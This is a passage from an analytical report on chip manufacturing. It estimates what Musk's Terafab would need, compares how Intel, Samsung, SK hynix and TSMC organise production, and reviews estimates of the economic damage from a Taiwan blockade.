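Musk has also said that no existing site combines all these steps, which is probably true if he means masks, advanced logic, memory, packaging and testing in one place. But in-house mask making, the part that matters most to the speed claim, is normal for large chip makers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Samsung also makes both logic and memory on its Pyeongtaek campus in South Korea. Only the full combination is new, and it does little to shorten the loop.

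### What one terawatt a year would take

Soon after the launch, the research firm Bernstein estimated what one terawatt of chips a year would require. It calculated how many Nvidia racks would draw that much power, how many chips those racks contain, and how many wafers those chips need. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, the result was 22.4 million wafers a year for GPUs and 2.7 million for their accompanying CPUs, or 25.1 million logic wafers in all. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2025, including those for much older kinds of chip.

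A modern leading-edge fab, or one phase of a larger fab, starts about 20,000 wafers a month, which is 240,000 a year. The number of fabs is then:

25.1 million ÷ 240,000 = about 105

If only 80% of the output works, the number of fabs needed rises from 105 to about 131 (105 ÷ 0.80). Tom's Hardware gives 126, apparently because it added 20% to 105 instead of dividing by 0.80. The adjustment itself may be a bigger problem, because it probably counts the same bad dies twice. Bernstein had already used assumptions about yield to get its wafer figures, according to Tom's Hardware, so 105 is the safer figure. At $30 billion per fab, 105 fabs would cost about $3.2 trillion for logic alone, compared with $3.9 trillion for 131.

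Estimates of the memory required are much further apart. Bernstein estimates 15.8 million wafers a year, while Yole, a market research firm, estimates 10 million a month, or 120 million a year, nearly eight times as many.

We can check both using the B300. If a rack of 72 draws 120 kilowatts, the lower end of the range Bernstein used, each B300 accounts for about 1.67 kilowatts, and one terawatt would power 600 million of them.

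| | Logic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per B300 | 2 | 8 stacks × 12 = 96 |
| Dies for one terawatt | 1.2 billion | 57.6 billion |
| Dies per wafer | 42 good ones | About 550, if all work |
| Wafers a year | 29 million | 105 million |

The logic result is close to Bernstein's, even though Bernstein assumed newer chips. The memory result is far above Bernstein's and close to Yole's, even before allowing for yield. The figure of 550 dies per wafer is approximate, but it would have to be off by a factor of more than six for Bernstein's memory estimate to be right. Bernstein may have left out some of the dies in each stack.

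Tom's Hardware calculates that nine memory fabs, each processing 150,000 wafers a month, could meet Bernstein's figure. Yole's would require about 67. At $20 billion each, the memory fabs would cost $180 billion under Bernstein's figure and about $1.3 trillion under Yole's. Memory may be nearly as hard to expand as logic, which Terafab's critics have focused on.

The supply of lithography machines is another constraint. Tom's Hardware assumes that each logic fab needs 100 of them, counting both EUV machines and the most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so 105 fabs would need 10,500. ASML shipped 179 such machines in 2025, and at that rate it would take 59 years to supply them all. Tom's Hardware, which estimates 126 fabs, gets 70 years. ASML is expanding, but at twice its 2025 rate it would still need about 29 years, even if it sold no machines to TSMC, Samsung or anyone else.

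Terafab's planned output is well short of a terawatt a year. The 300,000 logic wafers a month that it has discussed with equipment makers come to 3.6 million a year, one-seventh of Bernstein's figure. With chips like the B300, those wafers would provide the logic for about 126 gigawatts a year, but the 700,000 memory wafers a month would limit the total to about 80 gigawatts. Chips with less memory would raise that total, though not to near 1,000 gigawatts.

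Even these smaller plans would require memory production that rivals Samsung's entire estimated DRAM capacity. The logic production would need 15 fabs of the usual size, costing about $450 billion, or nearly four times the $119 billion in the county's notice. No published budget matches either the terawatt goal or the million wafers a month.

### The first phase on its own

The terawatt figures are little help in judging whether the first phase can succeed, because it is much smaller. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of one leading-edge logic fab at $25–35 billion. The $16.8 billion announced for the first phase is roughly half to two-thirds of that, and it is also supposed to cover memory and packaging.

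If SpaceX spent the whole sum on logic at $30 billion per 20,000 wafers a month, it would get capacity for about 11,000 wafers a month. At 21 B300s per wafer, that would supply logic for about 2.8 million accelerators a year, which would draw 4.7 gigawatts. That is less than half a percent of a terawatt, but SpaceX expects to have only a little over 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in total at the end of 2026, so a fab that size would matter a great deal to its owners if they could get the memory. Spending part of the money on memory and packaging would reduce the logic output.

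The staffing also suggests that Terafab's first phase is one fab at most. TSMC's first fab in Arizona employs about 3,000 people and has a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Abbott announced the same number of jobs for Terafab's first phase.

The possible order for 100 EUV machines would cost more than twice the first phase's budget, so it must be for later phases. ASML would also struggle to fill it. If ASML reaches its planned output in 2028 and maintains it, it will make about 415 standard EUV machines from 2027 to 2030, and the order would take almost a quarter of them. The assumed price of $400 million per machine suggests that at least some would be High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer features and that ASML makes in much smaller numbers.

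张 reports that ASML has included almost none of this demand in its forecasts. Other customers are already trying to place orders as far ahead as 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). In October, Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries, but did not directly answer an analyst who asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines.

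Volume production in 2028 looks unlikely. A finished accelerator takes roughly 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to final test, so the fab would have to start wafers between May and July 2028 to ship any by the end of that year. After the December permits, that leaves less than 20 months to build the fab, install the machines and get the process working. Cherney notes that leading-edge fabs in the United States can take three years or more to build, which would mean the end of 2029 at the earliest.

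SpaceX's applications for Texas tax relief also support this. The company expected the site to hold only $176 million of taxable property in 2027 and $4.2 billion in 2028, rising to $10.7 billion in 2029. $4.2 billion would not buy much of a leading-edge fab, though taxable value is not the same as spending and the plans may have changed since. Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and said only that volume production in late 2028 was possible.

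### The case for building it

The best argument for Terafab is guaranteed capacity, because a company that owns a fab decides which chips come first. Tesla's next AI chip, the AI5, may not reach volume production in 2027. According to 张, one reason is that Tesla's design partner, Global Unichip, gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft, Google and others. Tesla can pay more or find another foundry, but it can't make TSMC build faster.

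One owner could also expand logic, memory and packaging together, based on a single forecast. If that forecast proved too high, Terafab would have no other customers to take up the spare capacity, because the plan is for it to serve only Musk's companies.

Intel's involvement makes Terafab more realistic than it would be if a completely new chip maker were building it alone. Tom's Hardware estimates that developing a leading-edge process takes more than five years, and argues that hardly any of the work after the basic transistor design can be licensed. If Intel transfers a working 14A process and people who know how to run it, Terafab could skip much of that work. Intel also has a head start with the newest equipment. *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with High-NA EUV. Even so, a process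 moved to a new fab needs long rounds of adjustment before yields are good, and Intel would have to spare the engineers.

Texas has some advantages as a location. Fabs use helium to cool wafers during processing, and the United States is one of the world's largest producers, whereas Taiwan and South Korea depend on imports. This applies to any American fab, so it supports building in the United States more than putting everything on one site. SpaceX also plans gas-fired power plants in Grimes County. The fab would therefore not depend on the Texas grid, which failed in the freeze of February 2021, but it would still need gas to arrive in cold weather.

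Tom's Hardware concluded that Terafab was unrealistic at full scale but could work as partial vertical integration, making some of the chips that Musk's companies need. That seems right, because Tesla and SpaceX would not have to replace TSMC to benefit. A modest fab would give them chips in a shortage and a better fallback when they negotiate with foundries, including TSMC. Musk said in October that there had been talks with TSMC about cooperation.

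### What would still come from outside

Even a complete Terafab would depend on much of the existing supply chain. It would have to buy EUV machines, mask blanks, mask writers, bare wafers, photoresist and package substrates from the same few foreign suppliers as other chip makers. It would also need etching, deposition and inspection machines from companies such as Applied Materials and KLA, and from Japanese toolmakers. It would have to get the logic process, and people trained to run it, from Intel.

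Memory is the largest gap in the plan. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a DRAM process, and none of the project's named partners makes DRAM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron have the experience, but they have little reason to share it with a customer that wants to replace them. Terafab could buy memory from them at first and package it in Texas, but the HBM shortage would limit its output as it limits Nvidia's.

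For the same reason, Terafab would still depend on foreign governments even with everything on one site. The Netherlands could delay shipments of lithography machines, and Japan could delay photoresist and mask blanks. Terafab would no longer need finished wafers from Taiwan, but it would need a steady supply of materials and spare parts to keep its own machines running.

Terafab also has backup plans involving other companies' fabs. Samsung has begun trial production of the AI5 at its plant in Taylor, Texas. 张 reports that Tesla and Terafab are considering Intel's foundry business for the same chip if their own schedule slips. Tesla also plans to have TSMC and Samsung make the next chip, the AI6.

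## Samsung and Intel: companies that kept chip production in-house

Until the 1980s, nearly every chip company made its own designs in its own fabs. Most of the industry has since given up this arrangement, but Terafab would return to it. Companies that still work this way are called integrated device manufacturers. Intel and Samsung are the only two that still make leading-edge logic, so their results are the best available test of whether integration is worthwhile.

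### How design and manufacturing came apart

In the 1970s, engineers adjusted each chip's layout to the quirks of one production line, so designers and fab engineers had to work closely together. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, reduced what a designer needed to know about a fab to a short list of design rules. These were mostly minimum widths and gaps, all expressed as multiples of one length, λ. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide, or 6 micrometres if λ was 2 micrometres. When the fab improved and λ fell to 1 micrometre, the same drawing worked at half the size. A designer who followed the rules could send a layout to a fab without meeting its engineers. Foundries now supply a much longer list of rules as part of a "process design kit", which also includes software models of the transistors.

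Design rules made it possible to separate chip design from manufacturing, and rising costs gave companies a reason to. In the mid-1980s a new fab cost one or two hundred million dollars, and few designers sold enough chips to fill one. A leading-edge logic fab now costs $25–35 billion. The first fabless companies bought spare capacity from integrated firms, which could take it back when their own sales recovered and sometimes sold competing chips. Some design companies bought fabs or joined manufacturing ventures to secure their wafers, which is roughly what Musk's companies want to do now.

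Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987. Taiwan's government and Philips provided most of the money. TSMC sold no chips of its own, so it did not compete with its customers, and it could fill one fab with orders from many of them.

Owning a fab then became harder to justify. Accenture's *Going vertical* describes how Philips, Siemens and Motorola spun off chip businesses that had lost money in industry slumps, creating NXP, Infineon and Freescale. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as GlobalFoundries. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's fabs. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018.

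Industries do not always become more specialised. *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries* (2004) found that chemical companies were bringing stages of production back together after decades of specialisation, while chip and computer companies were still dividing production among separate firms.

Some chip companies never separated design from manufacturing. Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, used data on semiconductor firms to study how these integrated companies survived alongside specialists. They put more emphasis on systemic innovations, meaning improvements that require changes to both the design and the manufacturing process. DRAM makers, for example, improve their product mainly by reshaping the memory cell, which changes both. This may explain why SK hynix, Samsung and Micron still run their own fabs,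 while most designers of logic chips do not.

Integration has always had limits, though. Chip makers such as Intel and Texas Instruments once built some of their own production machines but now buy them from specialists.

### Intel's rise and its delays

For decades, Intel was the strongest case for keeping chip production in-house. It sold hundreds of millions of PC processors a year, enough to fill several fabs with a small number of designs. Its process engineers could tune the transistors for those designs, and its designers could plan for a process years before it was ready. In 2011, Intel began mass-producing FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leak less current, about three years before Samsung and TSMC did.

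The same closeness made Intel's delays more damaging. Intel had planned to mass-produce its 10 nanometre chips in 2016 but did not do so until 2019. It had tried to shrink the circuits a long way in one step, before EUV machines were ready for production, so some layers needed several exposures and yields were poor. Intel had designed new processors for that process and could not easily move them to another, so it kept selling desktop chips based on a 2015 design until 2021. AMD no longer depended on its own fabs, and in 2019 it launched processors made on TSMC's 7 nanometre process. In July 2020, Intel said its next process was late too, by about a year.

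Intel also made few phone chips. It turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone, and phone makers went on to buy over a billion processors a year, mostly from designers that used TSMC or Samsung. TSMC could use its share of those orders to find faults in each new process and to pay for the next one.

A fab's cost per wafer depends heavily on volume. As a rough illustration, suppose a fab costs $30 billion, can process 20,000 wafers a month and lasts ten years. At full load, its cost is $3 billion a year spread over 240,000 wafers, or $12,500 per wafer. At 60% load, it is about $20,800 per wafer, and the company also has to spread the cost of developing the process over fewer wafers.

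In 2021, Intel announced that it would make chips for outside customers and have other foundries make more of its own chips. TSMC made even the main processing dies for the PC chips that Intel launched in late 2024.

Intel still does more of the work in-house than most chip makers. According to Intel (2026), the company expanded its own mask shop in 2026. It also owns most of the mask-writer maker IMS Nanofabrication. But these assets did not prevent the delays at 10 nanometres, which came from the wafer process.

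A company that runs its own fabs is also exposed to accidents at them. An accident at Intel's plant in Israel was one reason for the company's weak forecast for the last quarter of 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목*.

### Intel's foundry business in late 2026

Intel reports its manufacturing arm, Intel Foundry, as if it were a separate company that sells wafers to Intel's product divisions. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers brought in $293 million of Intel Foundry's $5.8 billion in revenue, or about 5%, according to *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus, 2026). Subtracting Intel's internal sales from the total gives a similar figure, $288 million. The same subtraction gives about $0.4 billion for the third quarter, using figures from *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* (Martin, 2026).

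| Intel Foundry, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| From outside customers | $0.17 billion | $0.29 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 44 cents | 36 cents | 28 cents |

Losses at Intel's foundry business are shrinking as revenue grows, but the third quarter was its eleventh in a row with a loss, and its losses since the start of 2024 total about $30 billion. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel has cut the cost of its 18A process by 40%, but that the savings are reaching its products and its foundry business at different speeds.

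Two features of the accounts make these numbers harder to interpret. Intel sets the price its product divisions pay for wafers, so a higher price would shift some of the loss from the foundry to those divisions. They made an operating profit of $4.8 billion in the second quarter, and the company as a whole made $1.8 billion. Outside revenue may also appear to have grown faster than it has. It was $22 million in the second quarter of 2025, but Intel then sold 51% of Altera, a chip designer that has some of its products made in Intel's fabs, and Altera's purchases from those fabs now count as outside sales.

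On 18 November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Stan (2026) reports in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the unnamed company will use 18A-P, an improved version that Intel began making in small trial batches in June. This customer may not be the first, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained the discrepancy. 박 (2026) notes in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that Intel has not disclosed the size of the contract or when production will start.

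Packaging may be an easier way for Intel to win customers. Microsoft is the first company to say publicly that it will use EMIB, Intel's alternative to TSMC's CoWoS, for its own chips. EMIB joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, whereas CoWoS places them on a full interposer. Customers can buy EMIB packaging without moving their logic production away from TSMC, so they take less of a risk on Intel.

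The larger test is 14A, which Intel plans to put into volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*). In April, TrendForce named Tesla as the first 14A customer (*Intel Tapped as Tesla Wins First 14A Customer Spot in Terafab Push*). Eight large chip buyers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google, were reportedly evaluating the process in September (TechSpot, 2026, *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly*), though evaluating a process costs much less than designing a chip for it. Intel released version 0.9 of the design kit in October but did not name a new high-volume customer in its results that month (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

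Intel's capacity plans make it harder to find customers. In 2025, Tan said the company would "only add capacity when we have committed external demand", Manufacturing Dive reported. That was sensible after years of losses, but a large customer will want assurance of capacity before it commits a design. Intel also misjudged demand for its own products. It cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). By October, Tan's immediate priority was making more of Intel's own Xeon server processors.

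Outside customers may therefore have to compete with Intel's own chips for wafers, and AMD and Nvidia would be buying from a direct rival. TSMC was founded to solve this problem. A shortage at TSMC makes customers more willing to accept the risk of using Intel. Intel can also wait for customers, because it raised $23 billion by selling shares in 2026 and the US government is already a large shareholder.

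### Samsung and SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory

Samsung comes closer than Intel to what Terafab's owners have in mind. It makes masks, leading-edge logic, DRAM, HBM and advanced packages in-house, but it spreads the work across several sites, including wafer fabs at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, packaging plants at Cheonan and Onyang, and logic fabs in Texas.

Samsung and SK hynix are useful to compare because both sell HBM to Nvidia. SK hynix has no leading-edge logic fab, so it buys the base dies for its HBM4 from TSMC.

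| | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E base die | Own DRAM process | Own DRAM process |
| 12-layer HBM3E | Volume production from September 2024 | Nvidia's approval reported in September 2025 |
| HBM4 base die | TSMC, 12 nanometre-class process | Samsung's foundry, 4 nanometre process |
| DRAM dies in HBM4 | 1b generation | 1c generation, which is newer |
| Nvidia's certification of HBM4 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
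| Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% |

Nvidia does not usually announce when it approves a supplier's memory, so the HBM3E dates come from press reports and suppliers' statements. SK hynix began supplying the eight-layer version in March 2024. Samsung reportedly got Nvidia's approval for its eight-layer version in December 2024 and for its 12-layer version in September 2025. That put Samsung about nine months behind SK hynix on the eight-layer version and at least a year behind on the 12-layer version, while Nvidia was buying most of the world's HBM.

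Samsung recovered with HBM4. Jie (2026) reports in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* that Samsung announced its first commercial HBM4 shipments in February 2026 and that its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% in the first quarter to 33% in the second, while SK hynix's share fell to 50% from 64% a year earlier. Samsung expects HBM4 to bring in more than 60% of its HBM revenue in the second half of the year. AsiaAI.FYI's *Samsung Targets 40% HBM Share by Q4 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that Samsung's share will approach 40% in the fourth quarter, and Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* that it could overtake SK hynix in 2027.

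SK hynix is still Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and JPMorgan expects it to supply 54% of Nvidia's HBM in 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*). Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of the year (Wang, 2026, *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five*).

Samsung has a wider range of HBM buyers than SK hynix, partly because it struggled to sell to Nvidia. Nam cites estimates that Nvidia takes about 65% of SK hynix's HBM and will take 35% of Samsung's next year, with Google, Amazon, AMD and others taking the rest. That leaves Samsung less exposed if Nvidia loses ground to Google's TPUs and other custom chips.

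### What the comparison can show

SK hynix and Samsung both produced their own base dies for HBM3E and sent finished stacks to TSMC, which packaged them with Nvidia's logic. Samsung's logic fabs and accelerator packaging played no part in the product that Nvidia was slow to approve, so the HBM3E results do not show that SK hynix and TSMC beat Samsung because they specialised.

The more likely causes are in memory manufacturing and management. SK hynix solders the layers of a stack together and fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens and carries heat away. Samsung places a thin film between the layers and presses them together under heat, which is harder to do evenly as stacks get taller. Press reports in 2024 said that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, but Samsung denied this. Samsung had also reportedly cut back its HBM team in 2019,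 when the market was small.

HBM4 is a better test of in-house production, because Samsung makes the base die itself while SK hynix buys it from TSMC. Samsung advertises a higher top speed, 13 gigabits per second per connection compared with SK hynix's 11.7. But Samsung also uses a more advanced logic process for the base die and a newer generation of DRAM above it, and the lead could come from either, regardless of who owned the fabs.

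Market share is also a poor measure of quality during a shortage. When customers buy every HBM stack that passes their tests, a company can gain share just by having more capacity. Samsung has a very large DRAM business and can switch some of its production to HBM.

Samsung owned logic, memory and packaging both when it fell behind and when it caught up, so owning all three cannot be the main explanation for either. SK hynix and TSMC developed HBM4 together and got it certified in the same month as Samsung's. Terafab's owners therefore can't assume that owning both memory and logic will produce good HBM. They would still have to learn to make and stack DRAM, which is where Samsung seems to have had trouble.

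### Designing logic and memory together

The case for integration is stronger for future memory than for HBM3E. HBM4 doubles the data connections in each stack from 1,024 to 2,048, and the base die has to handle them all. Nvidia and other buyers also want custom base dies, which could take over some of the work the accelerator now does, such as controlling the memory.

A busier base die gives off more heat, and DRAM loses its charge faster when it is hot. Engineers could redesign the base die to use less power, change the memory cells to hold their charge longer, or improve the way heat leaves the stack. Kapoor associates this kind of systemic innovation with integrated firms. A company that makes all the parts can choose whichever fix is cheapest overall. Two companies would first have to agree on who makes the change and who pays for it, and neither would want to show the other all of its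 process data. When a stack fails, they may also disagree about whose part caused it.

Samsung can design the base die together with the memory above it, but TSMC makes both Nvidia's logic dies and SK hynix's base dies, so it can design the base die together with the processor beside it. That may be more useful if custom base dies mostly take over work from the processor. To have both advantages, Samsung would also need to make the accelerator's logic, and TSMC still makes Nvidia's main GPUs.

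Standards also reduce the need for a single owner. The industry has agreed on how an HBM4 stack connects to a processor, much as design rules settled what a designer could ask of a fab, so Nvidia can buy from three suppliers. A fully custom stack could perform better but would be harder to replace. *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung is well placed to supply custom memory for Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next accelerator. But Samsung and SK hynix both aim to ship a new eight-layer version of HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*), so Samsung's in-house base die has not given it an earlier target date for that product.

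For now, Samsung's integration may help it more in negotiations than in engineering, because it can offer scarce memory together with the services of a foundry that needs customers. In July, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, that covers both memory and foundry work. The companies expect it to be worth more than $200 billion over five years. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) describes similar talks with Nvidia in June about a newer version of HBM4 and a chip that Samsung's foundry might make.

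A memorandum is not a firm order, and if HBM becomes plentiful, customers will have less reason to give Samsung their logic work unless its foundry can compete with TSMC on yield and price. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Samsung's yield on its 2 nanometre process has reached about 70%. That would make Samsung a more serious alternative, but yields depend heavily on die size, and high yields are hardest to achieve on large AI chips.

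## TSMC in Taiwan, Arizona and Texas: one company on several sites

Like Samsung and Intel, TSMC keeps several production steps in-house, making its own masks, logic and packages. Since 2021 it has also been building versions of its Taiwanese fabs in Arizona. These fabs have reduced geographic concentration only slightly so far. They do not reduce supplier concentration, because a customer who moves an order from Taiwan to Phoenix still depends on TSMC.

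### What Taiwan and Arizona make

At the end of 2026, TSMC makes all of its 3 and 2 nanometre chips in Taiwan and does nearly all of its CoWoS packaging there. Arizona is its only site abroad for advanced logic, meaning processes of 7 nanometres and below. *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) puts Arizona's revenue at just over NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.3% of the company's total of about NT$1.2 trillion. Advanced processes account for about three-quarters of TSMC's wafer revenue, so Arizona's share of its advanced logic is 4 to 5% and Taiwan's is about 95%. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic capacity, so its plants in Taiwan have roughly 85% of the world total.

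The first Arizona fab has made chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a process of the 4 nanometre generation. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city is promoting the project, but the fab's revenue also suggests that it works well. Its quarterly revenue of NT$40 billion is $1.3 billion at about NT$31 to the dollar. At $17,500 a wafer, that is about 74,000 wafers in the quarter, or 25,000 a month. The fab's reported capacity is 20,000 a month, so it is probably running close to full, with TSMC charging somewhat more than $17,500 a wafer.

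Much of that output goes into phones. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports Apple's statement that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. A wafer holds about 500 good phone processors, so 100 million would take 200,000 of the 240,000 wafers the fab can process in a year. Apple's true share is smaller because its total includes chips for watches, but Nvidia and AMD still have to share the remaining capacity.

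Making chips in Arizona costs more than in Taiwan, though less than many people expected. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that American chips would cost at least 50% more. In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, put the difference for her company at more than 5% but less than 20%. Most of a wafer's cost comes from machines, which cost about the same everywhere. According to 何, the Arizona business made a profit of a little under NT$19 billion in the second quarter, nearly half its revenue. That profit is weak evidence about costs, because US grants and tax credits paid for part of the fab and TSMC decides how to divide income between its subsidiaries.

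### From a Phoenix wafer to a finished accelerator

TSMC can make the logic dies for Nvidia's B300 in Phoenix because they use a version of N4, a process its fab there runs. The masks come mostly from TSMC's own mask shops in Taiwan. After 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, the wafers have to leave the country because the United States has no large plant for the advanced packaging they need. 何 reports that some of Arizona's AI chips go to Taiwan for this step. There TSMC joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of it from South Korea, and mounts them on a substrate from Japan or Taiwan.

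| Step | Main location in late 2026 | Planned in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Taiwan | Mask shop at a possible TSMC fab in Texas, 2031 |
| Logic dies | Phoenix or Taiwan | More fabs in Phoenix from 2027 |
| HBM | South Korea | SK hynix stacking plant in Indiana, 2028 |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Amkor plant in Arizona, 2028; TSMC plant in Arizona, no date |
| Final testing | Taiwan | Some at Amkor's plant |

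Sending American-made dies to Taiwan for packaging and final testing adds little to the cost or the schedule. A cargo flight takes about a day, and the packaging and testing take about eight weeks wherever they happen. But the trip leaves the dies exposed to anything that closes Taiwan's ports and airports.

If TSMC gave the whole Phoenix fab to the B300, it would make 20,000 × 21 = 420,000 sets of logic dies a month, or about 5 million a year. But if Taiwan were cut off, nearly all of those dies would go into storage until other companies could package them. Intel and Amkor could eventually take on some of the work, but a package designed for CoWoS needs changes and new tests before another company can make it.

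Amkor's and TSMC's packaging plants would therefore do more for American supply in a Taiwan crisis than another logic fab. TSMC began early construction work on its plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar, but has not said when the plant will open or which chips it will handle. SK hynix's plant would stack memory in Indiana, but the DRAM dies would still come from Korea.

### How slowly the map changes

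TSMC has raised its planned spending in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. At a ceremony on 4 December 2026, President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that its figure had not changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the full plan, but only one of them is making chips.

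| TSMC site | Process | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nanometre | Building complete; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nanometre and A16 | Volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth fab | 2 nanometre generation or newer | Site preparation under way by July |
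| Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December; no production date |
| Brazos County, Texas | 2 nanometre or newer | No decision to build; production in 2031 if it goes ahead |

TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that the first Arizona fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan. That figure seems to count from the announcement in May 2020. Construction began in 2021, so a better figure is about three and a half years, still much slower than in Taiwan. TSMC (2022) planned to start 3 nanometre production at the second fab in 2026, but the fab is about a year behind that schedule. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC completed the second building in 2025 but did not plan to start moving in machines until the last quarter of 2026.

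The possible Texas fab shows how far ahead TSMC has to plan. In November 2026, TSMC applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, next to the county where Musk's companies plan to build Terafab. *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵* (黃, 2026) divides the sum into about $14 billion for machinery and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property. Construction would start in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031. *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Downing, 2026) reports that the plan also includes a mask shop inside the fab and that TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment spending for 2030. TSMC could therefore cancel most of the spending several years into construction.

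TSMC has not decided to build in Texas and is also considering more land in Arizona. It says Texas would be at a clear disadvantage without the tax break. GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) reports that the state expects the break to save TSMC $354.1 million over 20 years. That is only 1.6% of the planned investment, so suppliers and experienced staff in Phoenix may matter more. The local school board will hold a hearing on 10 December, and both the board and the governor must approve the terms.

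TSMC is allowing four years from the start of construction to commercial operation, even though it has built many fabs and already runs one in the United States. Musk's target for Terafab allows less than two years.

Taiwan's share will also fall slowly because TSMC keeps building there. In a hypothetical example, if TSMC could process 380,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan and 20,000 in Arizona, Taiwan would have 95% of the total. If Arizona then tripled to 60,000 while Taiwan grew to 500,000, Taiwan would still have 89%. TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nanometre and newer processes once it has finished all the announced fabs there, which would leave most of the rest in Taiwan.

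### What a blockade or a war would cost

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Published estimates of the economic damage vary from about $500 billion to $10 trillion, largely because they cover different events.

In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy BCG estimated the effect of Taiwan's foundries stopping for a year without a war. In 2023, Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, gave senators a higher range for a halt at TSMC. A 2022 study of a blockade by the research firm Rhodium Group assumed that Taiwan's trade stopped, but left out sanctions, fighting and any response from other governments. Bloomberg Economics included more consequences in January 2024. In its war scenario, fighting devastates Taiwan, the United States and its allies lose most of their trade with China, and financial markets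 fall.

| Source | Event | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion of electronics makers' revenue |
| Haines | TSMC stops production | $600 billion to over $1 trillion a year for several years |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Over $2 trillion of economic activity |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | About 5% of world output in the first year |
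| Bloomberg Economics | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

Adding these figures together or treating them as a range for one event would be wrong. Revenue is also a larger measure than output. When a phone maker loses a sale, its lost revenue includes the price of parts that its suppliers would also have counted as revenue. Economic output counts only the value each firm adds.

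In every case, the loss is much greater than TSMC's own lost sales, because a missing chip delays an expensive product. One logic wafer costs about $17,500 and supplies the dies for 20 working B300s after packaging losses. If each sells for $40,000, losing the wafer means losing $800,000 in sales.

The older estimates are probably too low for 2026. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, an annual rate of over $460 billion, which is nearly as much as the 2021 study's estimate of losses for all electronics makers. But the studies could not fully account for how companies would respond to a real shortage, such as by using old chips for longer or moving simpler products to other foundries.

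### A destroyed fab and an isolated one

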